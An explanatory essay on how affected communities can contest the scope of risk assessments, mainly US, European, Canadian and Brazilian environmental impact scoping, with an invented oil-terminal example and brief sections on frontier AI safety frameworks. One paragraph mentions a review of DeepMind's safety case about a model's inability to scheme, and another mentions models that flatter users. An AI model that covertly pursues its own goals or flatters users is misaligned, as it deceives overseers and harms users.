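# How affected people can contest the scope of a risk assessment

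## What the scope of a risk assessment is and how it can be disputed

A risk assessment is a study of what could go wrong with an activity, how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. Governments require such studies before they approve mines, dams, chemicals and reactors, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write them too. Every assessment has a scope, which is the set of things it examines, and a danger outside that scope doesn't affect the result, however serious it is.

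The scope of a risk assessment can decide whether a project is approved, as an invented case shows. A company wants to build an oil terminal on a bay. The permitting agency will approve it if the chance of a large spill is below 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years. Engineers study the tanks, pipes and loading arms and estimate the chance at 0.2% a year, or once in 500 years, so the terminal passes. But their study leaves out the 200 tankers a year that will sail up a narrow channel to reach the terminal. If each visit carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a large spill, the ships add 200 ÷ 20,000, or 1% a year. The total is then about 1.2% a year, or roughly once in 83 years, and the project fails. Over a working life of 30 years, the chance of at least one large spill is about 6% for the terminal alone and about 30% with the ships included.

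The gap grows if the engineers count tonnes of oil instead of spills. If a large spill at the terminal releases 500 tonnes on average and a tanker spill releases 10,000, the expected loss is 0.002 × 500 = 1 tonne a year without the ships and 101 tonnes with them. Both calculations are correct. The engineers who left out the ships may have judged every valve correctly, but their assessment doesn't cover the fishing villages along the channel. A court has ruled on a similar omission.

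### The parts of a scope

The US Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees environmental reviews by federal agencies, defined scope in its *Scoping Guidance* (1981) as "what will be covered, and in what detail". In practice, this definition includes at least seven choices, and an assessor can narrow the study through any of them.

| Part of the scope | Question | A narrow choice for the terminal | What drops out |
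|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | What does the project consist of? | Tanks, pipes, loading arms | Tanker traffic |
| Harms | Which kinds of damage count? | Oil spills | Fumes, lost fishing income |
| People | Whose losses count? | Workers and nearest neighbours | Villages along the channel |
| Places | How far from the site does the study extend? | The bay | The channel and outer coast |
| Period | Which years does it cover? | The first ten | Ageing tanks, dismantling |
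| Alternatives | What is the project compared with? | No terminal | Another port, a pipeline |
| Severity threshold | How bad must an event be to count? | Spills over 100 tonnes | Frequent small leaks |

People often dispute which activity a risk assessment should cover. Mulvihill's *Scoping*, a post on environmental assessment, describes Canadian developers who present a mine or a hydroelectric dam as separate from the new highway that serves it, while environmental groups insist that the two are one project. The area and period that an assessment covers matter most for cumulative effects, which build up from many sources. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, considers clear limits in space and time for these effects to be part of good scoping.

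The severity threshold is easier to overlook but has become important in AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss an influential definition of catastrophic harm that starts at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". A model that flatters its users may deepen their biases or harm them psychologically, but an assessment using that definition would leave out these harms. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a flaw in a system's goals becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides.

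General-purpose AI also makes the activity being assessed hard to define, because other firms build the same model into products in many sectors. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends stating what is inside the boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change over the period in question. In its worked example, a firm called RobotCorp vouches for its own configured version of Google's Gemini 2.5 agent but leaves the underlying model outside the boundary, an exclusion that readers can at least see and dispute.

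### Who draws the boundary

The assessor, meaning the body that carries out or signs off the risk assessment, usually sets its scope. Which body that is depends on the kind of study.

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely environmental effects, done before the authorities approve it. Scoping is the step before the analysis that decides what the study will cover. Natural Resources Wales explains in *What is scoping for Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) for marine developments* that the developer of a marine project in Wales submits a report and can ask the decision-maker for an opinion on what to include and exclude. The decision-maker consults official bodies before giving it. In Honduras, the public has 15 days to comment, and a government office then chooses which comments will enter the terms of reference, according to a country table by the International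 Institute for Sustainable Development. In the United States, where public scoping began, the lead agency makes the final decision on scope. The Council on Environmental Quality told agencies that people at a meeting should not be able to turn a minor issue into a major one by voting.

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of how an automated decision system, such as software that helps an office decide on benefit claims, is likely to affect people. The organisation that wants to use the system commonly fills in the assessment itself.

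Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have even more room to decide which risks they assess. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does when a model reaches set thresholds. These thresholds are mostly based on what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that this approach suits risks to fundamental rights poorly, since tests of a model's performance do not reveal them. Basing thresholds on capabilities therefore excludes some harms before anyone has discussed which harms to assess.

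A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Feakins and colleagues write that in established safety engineering, the work always begins with scoping the system and identifying its hazards. Someone has therefore chosen which hazards to consider before the argument starts.

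Assessors have a good reason to limit the scope. Mulvihill recalls that during the first decade of EIA, practitioners studied "everything under the sun" and produced enormous reports that left decision-makers no better informed. Scoping fixed this, though Mulvihill thinks its main effect since then has been to restrict assessments. As an extreme case, one commenter below the post says that nobody assessing a new reservoir for an Australian city will trace its effects through world food prices to hunger in Africa. Another commenter, a professional risk assessor, adds detail until more of it would no longer affect the decision. By that rule, the terminal study should include the tankers. But somebody has to make at least a rough estimate for the tankers before anyone can know this, and an assessor who has already excluded them has no reason to make one.

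Better technique cannot settle every dispute about scope. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) discusses whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Two engineers could agree on every fact about exhaust fumes and still answer differently. Ulrich (2022) concludes more generally, in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, that no method can identify the right boundary, so choosing one is a question of legitimacy. If that is correct, expertise alone does not entitle the assessor to decide. The people who may be harmed have a claim to be heard even if they know less about the technical details, though they should not necessarily win every dispute.

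### Why an omission is harder to attack than an estimate

If villagers think a risk estimate of 1 in 20,000 is too low, they can hire an engineer, collect accident records and recalculate it. If the assessment left out a subject, such as ships, they have no figure to recalculate. They must first show that the subject matters, often without the data the assessment would have gathered if it had covered it.

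People who dispute a scope must also notice what it leaves out, which people do badly. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system and a last branch for "all other problems". Some diagrams lacked several of the main branches, so readers should have assigned a larger share of failures to the last branch to cover the missing causes. Neither the students nor the experienced garage mechanics raised it enough. Mechanics whose diagram lacked three branches made only about half the needed increase. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found in later experiments that people who knew more about the subject did better but still fell short. These were laboratory tasks about a familiar machine, and nobody had a personal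 stake in a missing branch. A fishing village may well notice at once that an assessment omits tankers. The results apply more directly to the assessor's own staff and to officials who review the finished document, who are likely to mistake a tidy list for a complete one.

Sometimes even specialists cannot tell what a risk assessment covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own goals. The outside reviewers found that the argument's main claim was very broad, although it appeared to concern only severe harm from misalignment. They could not tell whether it also covered people misusing the model or harm from plain mistakes. An objector in that position has to establish what the assessor left out before asking for it to be included.

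The Council on Environmental Quality warned that anyone who could have raised a point during scoping but did not "will have a hard time prevailing" later, whether before the agency or in court. The agency must still assess a significant effect that comes to light after scoping. A point can also fail because it is vague. If a resident writes only "cultural impacts", the staff must guess what the resident meant and may guess wrong.

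### Routes of challenge

An affected party, meaning a person or group that may bear the harm but does not control the assessment, has five main routes.

- It can comment during scoping or on a draft, which is cheap but leaves the choice with the assessor.
- It can appeal to a court, which may order the assessor to redo the study if the law required the missing matter.
- It can press for an independent body, such as a public inquiry, that sets the questions itself after hearing from the people concerned.
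- It can seek a seat at the drafting table, where the participants write the list of risks that later assessments must cover.
- It can produce or commission a rival assessment with a different boundary and publish the result.

These routes differ most in who sets the scope. A commenter asks the assessor to change it, and a court can order the assessor to do so. People who conduct a rival study can set its scope without anyone's permission, but the permitting agency may be free to ignore the study. For AI, formal routes are scarce. Ziosi and colleagues report that many frameworks urge developers to involve affected people in scoping, but that methods for doing so remain limited or little used.

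### Telling whether a challenge worked

To tell whether a challenge to the scope really succeeded or only appeared to, it helps to ask whether affected parties raised the matter, whether the assessor included it in the scope and then analysed it, and whether the decision changed.

It is more common than one might expect for a risk assessment to include an issue in its scope without analysing it. The Council on Environmental Quality advises US agencies to respond to every priority issue from scoping, but accepts a short note on why an issue is not significant. In *Tip 7*, the Department of the Interior likewise tells staff to gather all the issues and briefly explain why they drop any. Suppose the terminal study lists "vessel traffic" among its topics but gives it one paragraph, stating that the port authority regulates ships. The villagers have got the topic included, but the estimate is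 still 0.2%. Ulrich, replying to a reader, treats including an aspect without considering it adequately as leaving it out.

Widening the scope of a risk assessment means analysing, at the request of affected parties, a matter that the assessor had left out. Merely mentioning the matter is not enough. The decision need not change for the scope to have widened, and whether it changes should be considered separately, because an agency can study a matter thoroughly and still carry on as planned. The Council described a railway project in which the agency invited local interest groups to design their own routes. The groups designed five, and their two favourites went into the environmental impact statement (EIS), the full written assessment that US law requires for federal actions with significant effects. This widened the range of alternatives. However, the agency did not let the groups judge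 the applicant's route by the same criteria as their own, and it ultimately chose the applicant's route.

Even four positive answers leave doubt about whether the residents' requests changed the scope. Suppose residents ask for ten additional matters to be studied and the final study covers six of them. If the agency's staff had put five of those six on their work plan before the first letter arrived, the letters can account for at most one.

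Political scientists who study lobbying also struggle to measure influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviewed three methods and found shortcomings in all of them. Process-tracing follows the record from request to outcome, which is difficult when important conversations went unrecorded. Asking participants who had influence relies on memories that may be self-serving. Comparing the outcome with what each group wanted cannot distinguish influence from luck. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) addresses the problem of luck by surveying interest-group leaders in eight European polities about how far they attained their goals. The survey includes leaders of organisations that lobby little or not at all, which allows a comparison with groups that get their way without asking, something a count of granted requests cannot provide.

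Suppose villagers want a risk assessment to include tankers. The best available evidence that they changed its scope is usually a dated sequence: a draft without the tankers, a letter asking for them, and a later draft that includes them and cites the letter as the reason. A court order to redo the study is even stronger evidence. A final text that merely matches the villagers' wishes is weak evidence, because the agency may have planned to include the tankers anyway. The villagers may also influence the scope without leaving any trace in the file, for example if the agency includes the tankers from the start because it expects a lawsuit.

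## What scoping rules let the public do

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, required US agencies to write environmental impact statements but gave nearby residents no say in what went into them. Agencies often chose the issues and alternatives out of public view. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality changed this with rules that called for "an early and open process for determining the scope of issues", and these rules were the model of public scoping for almost half a century.

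The rules required an agency to give public notice, separate the significant issues from the insignificant ones, divide up the writing, identify related studies and plan a schedule. The Council encouraged public meetings but did not require them, because it saw no sense in dictating to more than 100 agencies how they should deal with the public. People therefore had no right to a meeting. The Council's 1981 memorandum described what agencies had tried in the first years and what the Council thought they should do.

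### From the notice to the list of issues

Scoping began with a notice of intent, which the agency had to publish in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The Council on Environmental Quality conceded that the Register was "of little use" for reaching individuals or local groups, and recommended notices in local papers and individual notice to the owners of land next to the site. One agency's staff had avoided contacting people directly because they feared that anyone they missed would accuse them of favouritism. They relied on press releases, and many people heard of the meetings too late.

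Even good notice is limited by what the agency already believes the project includes. In the oil terminal case, an agency that wrote to every adjoining landowner would reach people around the bay but miss the fishing villages along the channel, because it had not yet considered the tankers part of the project.

The invitation was supposed to come with an information packet containing a description of the proposal, maps, and a first list of impacts and alternatives. The Council found that people who first learn what a project is at the meeting can rarely say anything useful about it. Timing was also difficult, because the agency could not yet explain its plan if it asked too early and might already have made the important choices if it waited.

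The Council recommended a meeting format that the Army Corps of Engineers used. Staff explained the project, took questions and then, if more than 15 or 20 people had come, split them into groups of eight to ten. Each group listed the impacts and alternatives it wanted the agency to study and ranked them as high, medium or low priority. An official sat with each group, preferably without leading it, and wrote every suggestion on a large pad that everyone could see. Some agencies let each group report only its top few issues. The Council warned against this because an issue that many people rank in the middle may still be important.

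The agency then sorted the issues and could remove some as well as add others. Scoping was designed to allow this from the start. The Council on Environmental Quality (1978) wanted less paperwork and expected statements to stay under 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. Under the last version of the scoping rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Environmental Impact Statement* (2024), agencies still had to use scoping for "eliminating from further study unimportant issues". But agencies complained to the Council that they could not concentrate on the major issues because public groups raised so many minor ones, and the Council agreed that adding an issue is always easier than dropping one. It advised agencies to seek agreement on the least important issues and cover them in a few lines.

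The public had few rights between the meeting and the draft statement. Some agencies sent participants a list of the issues they had chosen, with reasons, but no rule required this. The Council on Environmental Quality thought such a list was fair to people who had commented only by post, because agencies had admitted that "letters instead of meetings seem to get disregarded easier". Residents who received no list had to wait for the draft to find out whether the agency had kept their suggestions or dismissed them in a short note. Nobody could appeal against the scope itself. Objectors had to wait for the final decision and then sue, arguing that the statement behind it was inadequate.

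Under these rules, the villagers would have done best to write early and name an effect. The Council noticed that people, including agency staff, tend to list causes, such as oil and gas development, and leave out the damage they fear. A letter that describes oil from a grounded tanker reaching the spawning grounds in the channel, rather than just "tanker traffic", gives an analyst an effect to estimate and makes a one-line dismissal harder to defend.

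### Scoping in Europe and Canada

European Union law gives developers, but not the public, the right to start a scoping procedure. Under the 2011 directive on environmental impact assessment, amended in 2014, a developer can ask the competent authority for a scoping opinion, as developers of marine projects in Wales can. The authority must consult environmental and local authorities before giving its opinion, and the developer must then base the report on it. The directive does not require public consultation at this stage, although member states may. People can comment once the report exists, when adding a missing subject means new fieldwork and delay.

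England kept this model after leaving the EU. Its 2017 planning regulations give the local authority five weeks to consult bodies such as Natural England and the Environment Agency and issue a scoping opinion. If the authority misses the deadline, the developer can ask the Secretary of State instead. Neighbours have no such right, and they cannot demand an opinion if the developer has not asked for one. They can still write to the authority, which may well read what they send but need not reply.

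Parliament has since made the British position less settled. The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 allows ministers to replace environmental impact assessment with "environmental outcomes reports", which would measure projects against outcomes that ministers specify. Part of the argument about scope would then move from individual projects to the national list of outcomes. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 removes the duty on developers of nationally significant projects, such as power lines and ports, to consult before they apply. That consultation had been the public's main formal chance to point out a gap before the developer finished the environmental statement.

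Canada involves the public much earlier. Under the Impact Assessment Act of 2019, a developer files an initial description of the project, and the federal Impact Assessment Agency must invite public comments on it. The agency then publishes a summary of the issues, including those the public raised, and the developer must explain how it intends to address them. If the agency decides that a full assessment is necessary, it issues tailored guidelines listing the information and studies the project requires, normally after publishing a draft for comment. This planning phase can last up to 180 days.

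The Canadian agency must also run a participant funding programme that covers the planning phase. A village association can use the money to pay a marine engineer to read the project description while the list of studies can still be changed. The US rules of 1978 provided no such fund. A modest grant at this stage may help objectors who start without data more than a longer comment period would.

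Two changes have narrowed the Canadian process. After the Supreme Court of Canada found much of the Act unconstitutional in 2023, Parliament amended it in 2024 to focus on effects within federal jurisdiction. The Building Canada Act of 2025 then allowed the cabinet to name projects of national interest. These projects, which are likely to be among the largest, skip most of the planning phase, when public comment could most easily have changed the guidelines.

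The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, which dates from the 1980s, assembles a panel of independent experts for each case and publishes its advice. It originally had to advise the authority on the scope of every assessment. Members of the public could comment on the notice of intent, and a suggestion that convinced the panel reached the authority with expert support. A 2010 reform made the commission's scoping advice voluntary. Since January 2024, when a new Environment and Planning Act took effect, authorities have had to seek the commission's review of assessments for plans, but not for individual projects.

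| System | Who decides the scope | Reasons for rejecting a suggestion | Challenge to the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules, 1978 to 2025 | Lead agency | Brief explanation in the statement | By suing over the final decision |
| EU directive | Authority, if it gives an opinion; otherwise the developer | None owed to the public at this stage | Each member state chooses the stage |
| England | As under the directive | None owed to the public at this stage | No statutory appeal for objectors; usually a court challenge to the planning consent |
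| Canada | Impact Assessment Agency | Published summary of issues, but no duty to answer each comment | No statutory appeal; judicial review in the Federal Court |
| Netherlands | Competent authority | Reasons for departing from advice that the law requires | Normally together with the final decision |

Affected people cannot set the scope themselves in any of these systems. Canada offers them the most help in arguing for a change, and the older Dutch arrangement gave them an independent body to persuade.

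### What the repeal of the US rules left in place

The US scoping rules rested on a 1977 order in which President Carter directed the Council on Environmental Quality to issue binding regulations and told agencies to obey them. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Council concluded that it had no authority to bind other agencies without the order. It repealed the regulations through an interim rule published in February 2025. The repeal took effect on 11 April 2025, according to Greene's *DHS NEPA Procedures* (2026), and the Council made it final on 8 January 2026.

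The public could comment on the repeal, but the Council on Environmental Quality adopted the rule without changes. It received about 108,000 submissions, of which some 90,000 were form letters and about 457 were unique comments. Some commenters objected that the repeal was due to take effect only 15 days after the comment period closed. The Council replied that the law had not required it to ask for comments. Supporters of the repeal argued that opponents of development had used NEPA to delay useful infrastructure, and that each agency could now fit the procedure to its own programmes.

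One duty survived because Congress had put it in the statute. Since 2023, NEPA has required all federal agencies to ask the public, in every notice of intent to prepare an environmental impact statement, for comments on alternatives and effects and for relevant information and studies. No agency can repeal this duty, but it is narrower than the old one. It does not specify how long people have to respond, whether the agency must hold a meeting or how it must sort the replies.

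More than a dozen departments and agencies issued new procedures or withdrew old ones in the summer of 2025, so those details now vary. The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Draft NEPA Template* (2025) offered them a common text, but only as technical assistance. The Department of Energy shows how much an agency can leave to its own discretion. In the Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2025), the wording moves between duty and advice:

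- The department "should" publish a notice of intent, and the notice "shall" request public comment.
- The notice should describe any scoping meetings that the department plans, but nothing obliges it to hold one.
- The department need not publish a draft statement for comment.
- For an environmental assessment, the shorter study that determines whether effects are significant, it "may" ask for scoping comments.

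Dropping the draft can take away residents' second chance to object. Under the old rules, a resident whose letter had gone unanswered could see from the draft that the tankers were missing and object again. If the department publishes only the final statement, the resident discovers the omission after the analysis is over.

In its guidance on scope, the Department of Energy also tells staff that they should ordinarily leave out the effects of separate projects, especially projects it does not regulate. If there is an applicant, the alternatives must meet the applicant's goals, so a company that wants a terminal on its own land can easily argue against studying another port. But staff must record in the statement where and how they drew "a reasonable and manageable line" around effects that occur far away or much later. An objector can use that record because it states the choice to leave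 effects out, which might otherwise go unmentioned.

These terms may be hard to enforce, because the department wrote that the procedures are not a regulation, confer no legal rights and leave it free to do things differently in a particular case. An objector can still rely on NEPA itself, but the courts now defer heavily to agencies on scope after the Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling of May 2025. In *CATF Comments on DOE NEPA Procedures* (2025), the Clean Air Task Force urged the department to restore its requirements for early notice and public scoping, and argued that it could speed up reviews without giving up public participation.

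Other agencies' requirements may differ from the Energy Department's, because each agency wrote its own text. The Department of the Interior (2026) kept some of its regulations and moved other procedures into a handbook, which is easier to revise. Agencies still carry out scoping. Early in 2026, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened scoping on a programme to clean up contaminated land that the government had transferred to Alaska Native corporations. It asked for help identifying the scope of analysis, reasonable alternatives and sources of information. Such a notice shows that an agency chose to ask for help with the scope, or that the statute required it to, but not that the public could have demanded a meeting or a draft.

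The EPA proposed changes to its own procedures in June 2026. *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the agency called the changes minor and that its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said they would not weaken "a single environmental protection". The proposal limits an environmental impact statement to 150 pages and two years, as Congress required in 2023. Final statements had recently averaged 661 pages and 2.8 years. Under such tight limits, scoping becomes mainly a process of eliminating issues, because each added issue leaves fewer pages and less time for the others.

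Publishing a draft would become optional at the EPA too, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* (2026). The agency would also delete a passage about making efforts to involve affected communities, "including minority communities, low-income communities, or federally-recognized Indian tribal communities". The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed Rule Narrowing NEPA Requirements* (2026) traces this deletion to an executive order on discrimination. People from these communities could still comment, but the agency would no longer have a written instruction to seek them out, which the fishing villages in the terminal example would need.

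The most important part of the proposal concerns which effects count. The EPA would generally not consider effects that are "remote in time, geographically remote, or the product of a lengthy causal chain" (quoted in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Narrows NEPA Analysis for Climate Impacts*). Guillén adds that the agency would generally leave out separate projects that a third party would have to initiate. An agency with such a rule could tell the villagers that shipping companies, not the terminal's owner, will send the tankers up the channel. The villagers could still argue that the ships come only because of the terminal and are therefore an effect of the project, but the rule would give the agency a standard reply.

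In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed limiting its environmental reviews by type of harm. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *NRC Proposed Rule Narrowing NEPA Requirements* (2026), the proposed definition of "effects" centres on radiation and, in some cases, the chemical hazards of radioactive materials. It leaves out dust, noise and non-radiological air and water quality. If the commission adopts this definition, the rule will already have excluded years of construction dust by the time a resident complains about it at the scoping stage. People can contest the exclusion during the rulemaking, but that takes place long before most of those affected know that anyone plans a reactor near them.

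Johansson (2026) noted in *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses* that by late November 2026 there was no sign that the EPA had finalized its proposal. On 18 November, the Department of Homeland Security published its own draft to replace a 2014 directive and a 2017 manual. Greene reports that the department expects to use categorical exclusions more. These are classes of action that normally have no significant effect and so need no environmental impact statement. For such actions, there is no notice of intent and no statutory request for comments.

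The Homeland Security draft also favours broad reviews of whole programmes, on which later reviews of single sites can build. This practice, called tiering, avoids repetition but can leave people unsure when to speak. By 1981, the Council on Environmental Quality had advised agencies to tell participants at which stage they would examine a postponed issue. Without that information, residents worried about flooding may be told during the programme review that their concern belongs in the site review, and then during the site review that the programme review has already covered it.

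## How often public input changes an environmental assessment

Researchers have studied how often public comments change an environmental assessment by interviewing officials, surveying agencies and comparing draft statements with final ones. Their answers range from hardly ever to most of the time, mainly because they counted different things.

Public input can widen the scope of an assessment, change the decision that follows it, or both. The decision changes when the agency picks a different option, attaches a condition or refuses the project. In the oil terminal example, the villagers would change only the scope if the agency studied the tankers at their request, concluded that tankers add almost no risk and approved the terminal as planned. They would change only the decision if the agency never studied the tankers but required a tug to escort each one, to quiet the complaints. The tug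 may well protect them better than an analysis that nobody acts on, but without the analysis they can't tell whether one tug per tanker is enough.

### How practitioners settle the scope

Adding a subject is easiest during scoping, yet many practitioners prefer to scope without the public. Snell and Cowell (2006), in *Scoping in environmental impact assessment*, interviewed practitioners in the United Kingdom, where scoping is optional. The practitioners justified their approach mainly by the need for efficient decisions. They left the public out because they thought that it was too early to consult and that consultation would cause delay and might cause confusion.

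The British practitioners nevertheless tended to include issues rather than leave them out. Snell and Cowell attributed this habit to fear of a legal challenge rather than caution about the environment, and found that it reinforced standard lists of topics. A lawyer can spot a missing chapter on noise by comparing a report with earlier ones, but a novel risk, or one that builds up indirectly from several projects, has no such precedent, so fear of a lawsuit gives nobody a reason to look for it. The threat of litigation therefore helps most when people's worries resemble those in past cases. For the fishing villages, its value would depend on whether earlier terminal studies had covered ships.

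Fear of the courts has a similar effect in the United States. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley 2026) reviews the evidence on laws such as NEPA and concludes that most of their cost comes from the measures agencies and developers take to guard against losing in court. A duty to consider effects has no clear stopping point, because an agency can always evaluate one more alternative or engage one more expert. Bagley concedes that the available studies do not allow a reliable estimate of the total burden. If Bagley is right about the cause, the length of an impact statement is a poor guide to how well the agency listened, because staff may add pages to deter a plaintiff without studying anything that local people raised.

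Brazilian federal practice favored long descriptions, and the public had almost no say in what they contained. In *Advancing scoping practice in environmental impact assessment*, Borioni, Gallardo and Sánchez (2017) selected ten projects with complete records from the 317 that the federal environmental agency, Ibama, had approved by February 2012. They chose projects of different types, including a dam, a gas pipeline, a railway and a port terminal. They read the files and interviewed 12 senior officials who prepare terms of reference, the documents that specify what consultants should study.

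The developer writes the first draft of the terms of reference, and Ibama amends it after meeting the developer and its consultant. No rule requires public participation. Other government agencies took part in eight of the ten cases, but the public took part in only one, the Belo Monte dam in the Amazon, where the organisers held workshops with affected people. Borioni and colleagues found no evidence in the files that this participation influenced the terms.

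They also scored each set of terms from 0 to 24 for how closely it fitted its project. Belo Monte scored highest, with only 6 points, and two projects scored 0. None of the ten sets of terms specified which alternatives the developer had to examine. The workshops might partly explain Belo Monte's small lead, but the dam was also highly controversial, which could have made officials more careful anyway.

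Local people's concerns about the port terminal came to light only at the public hearing, after the consultants had written the statement. Ibama then asked the developer for more information, which seems to have genuinely widened the assessment, although late. The review took 20 months, largely because the developer had to supply detailed additional data on existing conditions. Borioni and colleagues argue that careful scoping could prevent such delays. That is plausible, but reviews of all ten projects averaged 20.9 months, so the comparison does not show how much time earlier consultation would have saved.

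Eight of the 12 Ibama officials said that participation could reveal impacts that might otherwise be missed. Staff also had a personal reason to keep the list of topics long. Under Brazil's environmental crimes law, prosecutors can charge officials they believe made a licence easier to get, so an official takes a risk by deleting a minor issue but not by failing to invite the neighbours.

American transport officials gave a much more favourable account of public scoping. Slotterback and Sloper (2008), in *Scoping in Environmental Review for Transportation Projects*, surveyed staff of state transport departments online in spring 2007 and received answers from 46 of the 50 states. They averaged the answers when several people from one state replied. Five states gave the public no part in scoping. In 13 of the other 41, respondents said that public involvement had substantial effects on the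 content and outcomes of scoping. Respondents in 27 states reported some effects, and those in one state reported minimal effects.

The survey also asked which parts of the review other government agencies and the public had affected.

| Part of the review | States reporting an effect of other agencies (of 45) | States reporting an effect of the public (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives selected for study | 100% | 83% |
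| Key impacts to focus on | 87% | 76% |
| Data to consider | 84% | 71% |
| Measures to reduce harm | 80% | 59% |
| Type, design or route of the project | 58% | 61% |
| Methods of analysis | 42% | 17% |

Three quarters of these states reported that the public had affected the choice of key impacts, which is part of setting the scope. But the figures are percentages of states, not of projects, so a department could report an effect if it remembered one highway study in which a resident's suggestion had mattered. Most respondents coordinated environmental reviews for their departments, so they were also judging their own work.

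The departments' methods suggest that the public had a more limited role. Thirty-eight of the 41 states held open houses, but only 14 let the public review or comment on a draft of the scoping document. Other agencies could do so in 30 of 45 states.

The low figure for methods also matters, because the method can determine how much adding a topic helps. The villagers might get tankers added to the list but lose most of the benefit if the agency counts spills and ignores how many tonnes of oil each one releases.

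### Changes between the draft and the final statement

Larger counts are available for the stage when people comment on an agency's published draft statement. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 US environmental impact statement processes spanning 22 years and reported that public comments led to substantive changes in the decision in 62% of cases.

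They also gave separate figures for three kinds of change. The preferred alternative is the option the agency favours, and mitigation means measures to reduce the harm.

| What the agency changed | Statements with the change | Statements in which it credited comments | Credited changes as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 78 of 108 | 69 | 64% |
| Mitigation plans | 45 of 108 | 45 | 42% |
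| Preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 | 20% (reported as 11%) |

The agencies credited comments for changes to alternatives in 69 of the study's 108 statements (64%), or 88% of the 78 statements in which alternatives changed.

Two of the headline figures do not match the counts. Twenty-one of 104 statements is 20%, but the abstract reports that 11% of cases, or about 12 statements, led to "an entirely new preferred alternative". In the other nine, perhaps the agency switched to an option already in the draft. The overall figure of 62% is also lower than the 64% for changes to alternatives alone, even though it should include every statement with any of the three changes. The researchers may have used a stricter test for the overall figure. The safest reading is that roughly three statements in five changed.

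Stava and colleagues relied on agencies' own explanations to decide whether public comments had caused a change. Agencies credited comments for all 45 changes to mitigation plans. But agencies also revise plans because of new data, tight budgets or second thoughts among their staff, and these probably contributed to some of the 45 changes. An agency that must show it considered the comments has a reason to credit them for a change it would have made anyway.

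Counting by statement also makes success look more common than it is for any one commenter. If a draft attracts 500 different suggestions and the agency adopts one, the statement counts as changed even though the agency rejected the other 499.

Four members of the research team, including Stava and Emerson, argued for public comment in an Arizona newspaper column. They said they did the study to assess critics' claims that these discussions are ineffective and a waste of time, and they urged readers to track projects early and join community groups. Their views don't invalidate the counts, but the result would be more convincing if a second team coded the same statements.

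An earlier text-mining study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, collected the drafts, public comments and final statements for 27 California water and energy projects whose final statements appeared between 2012 and 2017. They reasoned that if agencies took comments seriously, the subjects commenters stressed should fill a larger share of the final statement than of the draft.

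To measure those shares, they trained a neural network to sort sentences into seven subjects: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, aesthetics, social and cultural matters, and climate change. The training sentences came from more than 9,000 federal documents. The researchers added sentences from Wikipedia pages, including those on beer and *Star Trek*, as examples of text unrelated to environmental impacts. They then compared the share of sentences on each subject in the draft, the comments and the final statement.

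The commenters often stressed different subjects from the drafts, but the final statements did not shift towards those subjects. The researchers could not distinguish the average change from zero for any of the seven subjects. The median statement grew by 23 pages but kept much the same mix of subjects.

Both results could be true of a single project. Suppose the draft for the oil terminal has 2,000 sentences about environmental impacts, 500 of them about water. After the villagers write in, the agency adds 40 sentences on tanker spills in the channel. The share devoted to water rises from 25% to 26.5%, a shift that would be hard to notice in a study of 27 projects. But in those sentences the agency raises the estimated chance of a large spill from 0.2% to 1.2% a year. If it then requires tugs, Stava and colleagues would find a change in mitigation, while Ulibarri and colleagues would find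 almost no change in emphasis.

An agency might move an access road in response to a comment without changing its analysis of any harm. That could count as a changed alternative, but it would not widen the assessment's scope.

Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a conclusion that was reversed without a change in length. For example, a draft might call the harm to an endangered species insignificant and the final statement might call it significant. They saw no major reversals in the statements they read by hand and doubt that such cases are widespread. They also left out the appendices, where agencies usually answer comments one by one, because they wanted to know whether the comments had affected the main text.

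Ulibarri and colleagues noted that agencies often mentioned ten or more alternatives from the scoping stage but carried only a few into the draft, and judged that only one or two were "truly in play". If that was common among the 108 statements, many of the changes to alternatives that produced the high figure were probably adjustments to an option the agency already favoured. The much lower figure for new preferred alternatives is consistent with this. Comments on drafts seem to modify projects fairly often but only rarely to change what the assessment covers.

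### The missing studies of scoping comments

Both document studies mainly cover comments that people made after the agency had settled the scope, so a successful earlier challenge can look like a failure. If the villagers had persuaded the agency during scoping to study the tankers, the draft would already cover the tankers. The villagers might then have nothing to add, and the final statement would match the draft. Ulibarri and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that after almost 50 years of NEPA, experienced staff may also include what they expect people to ask for.

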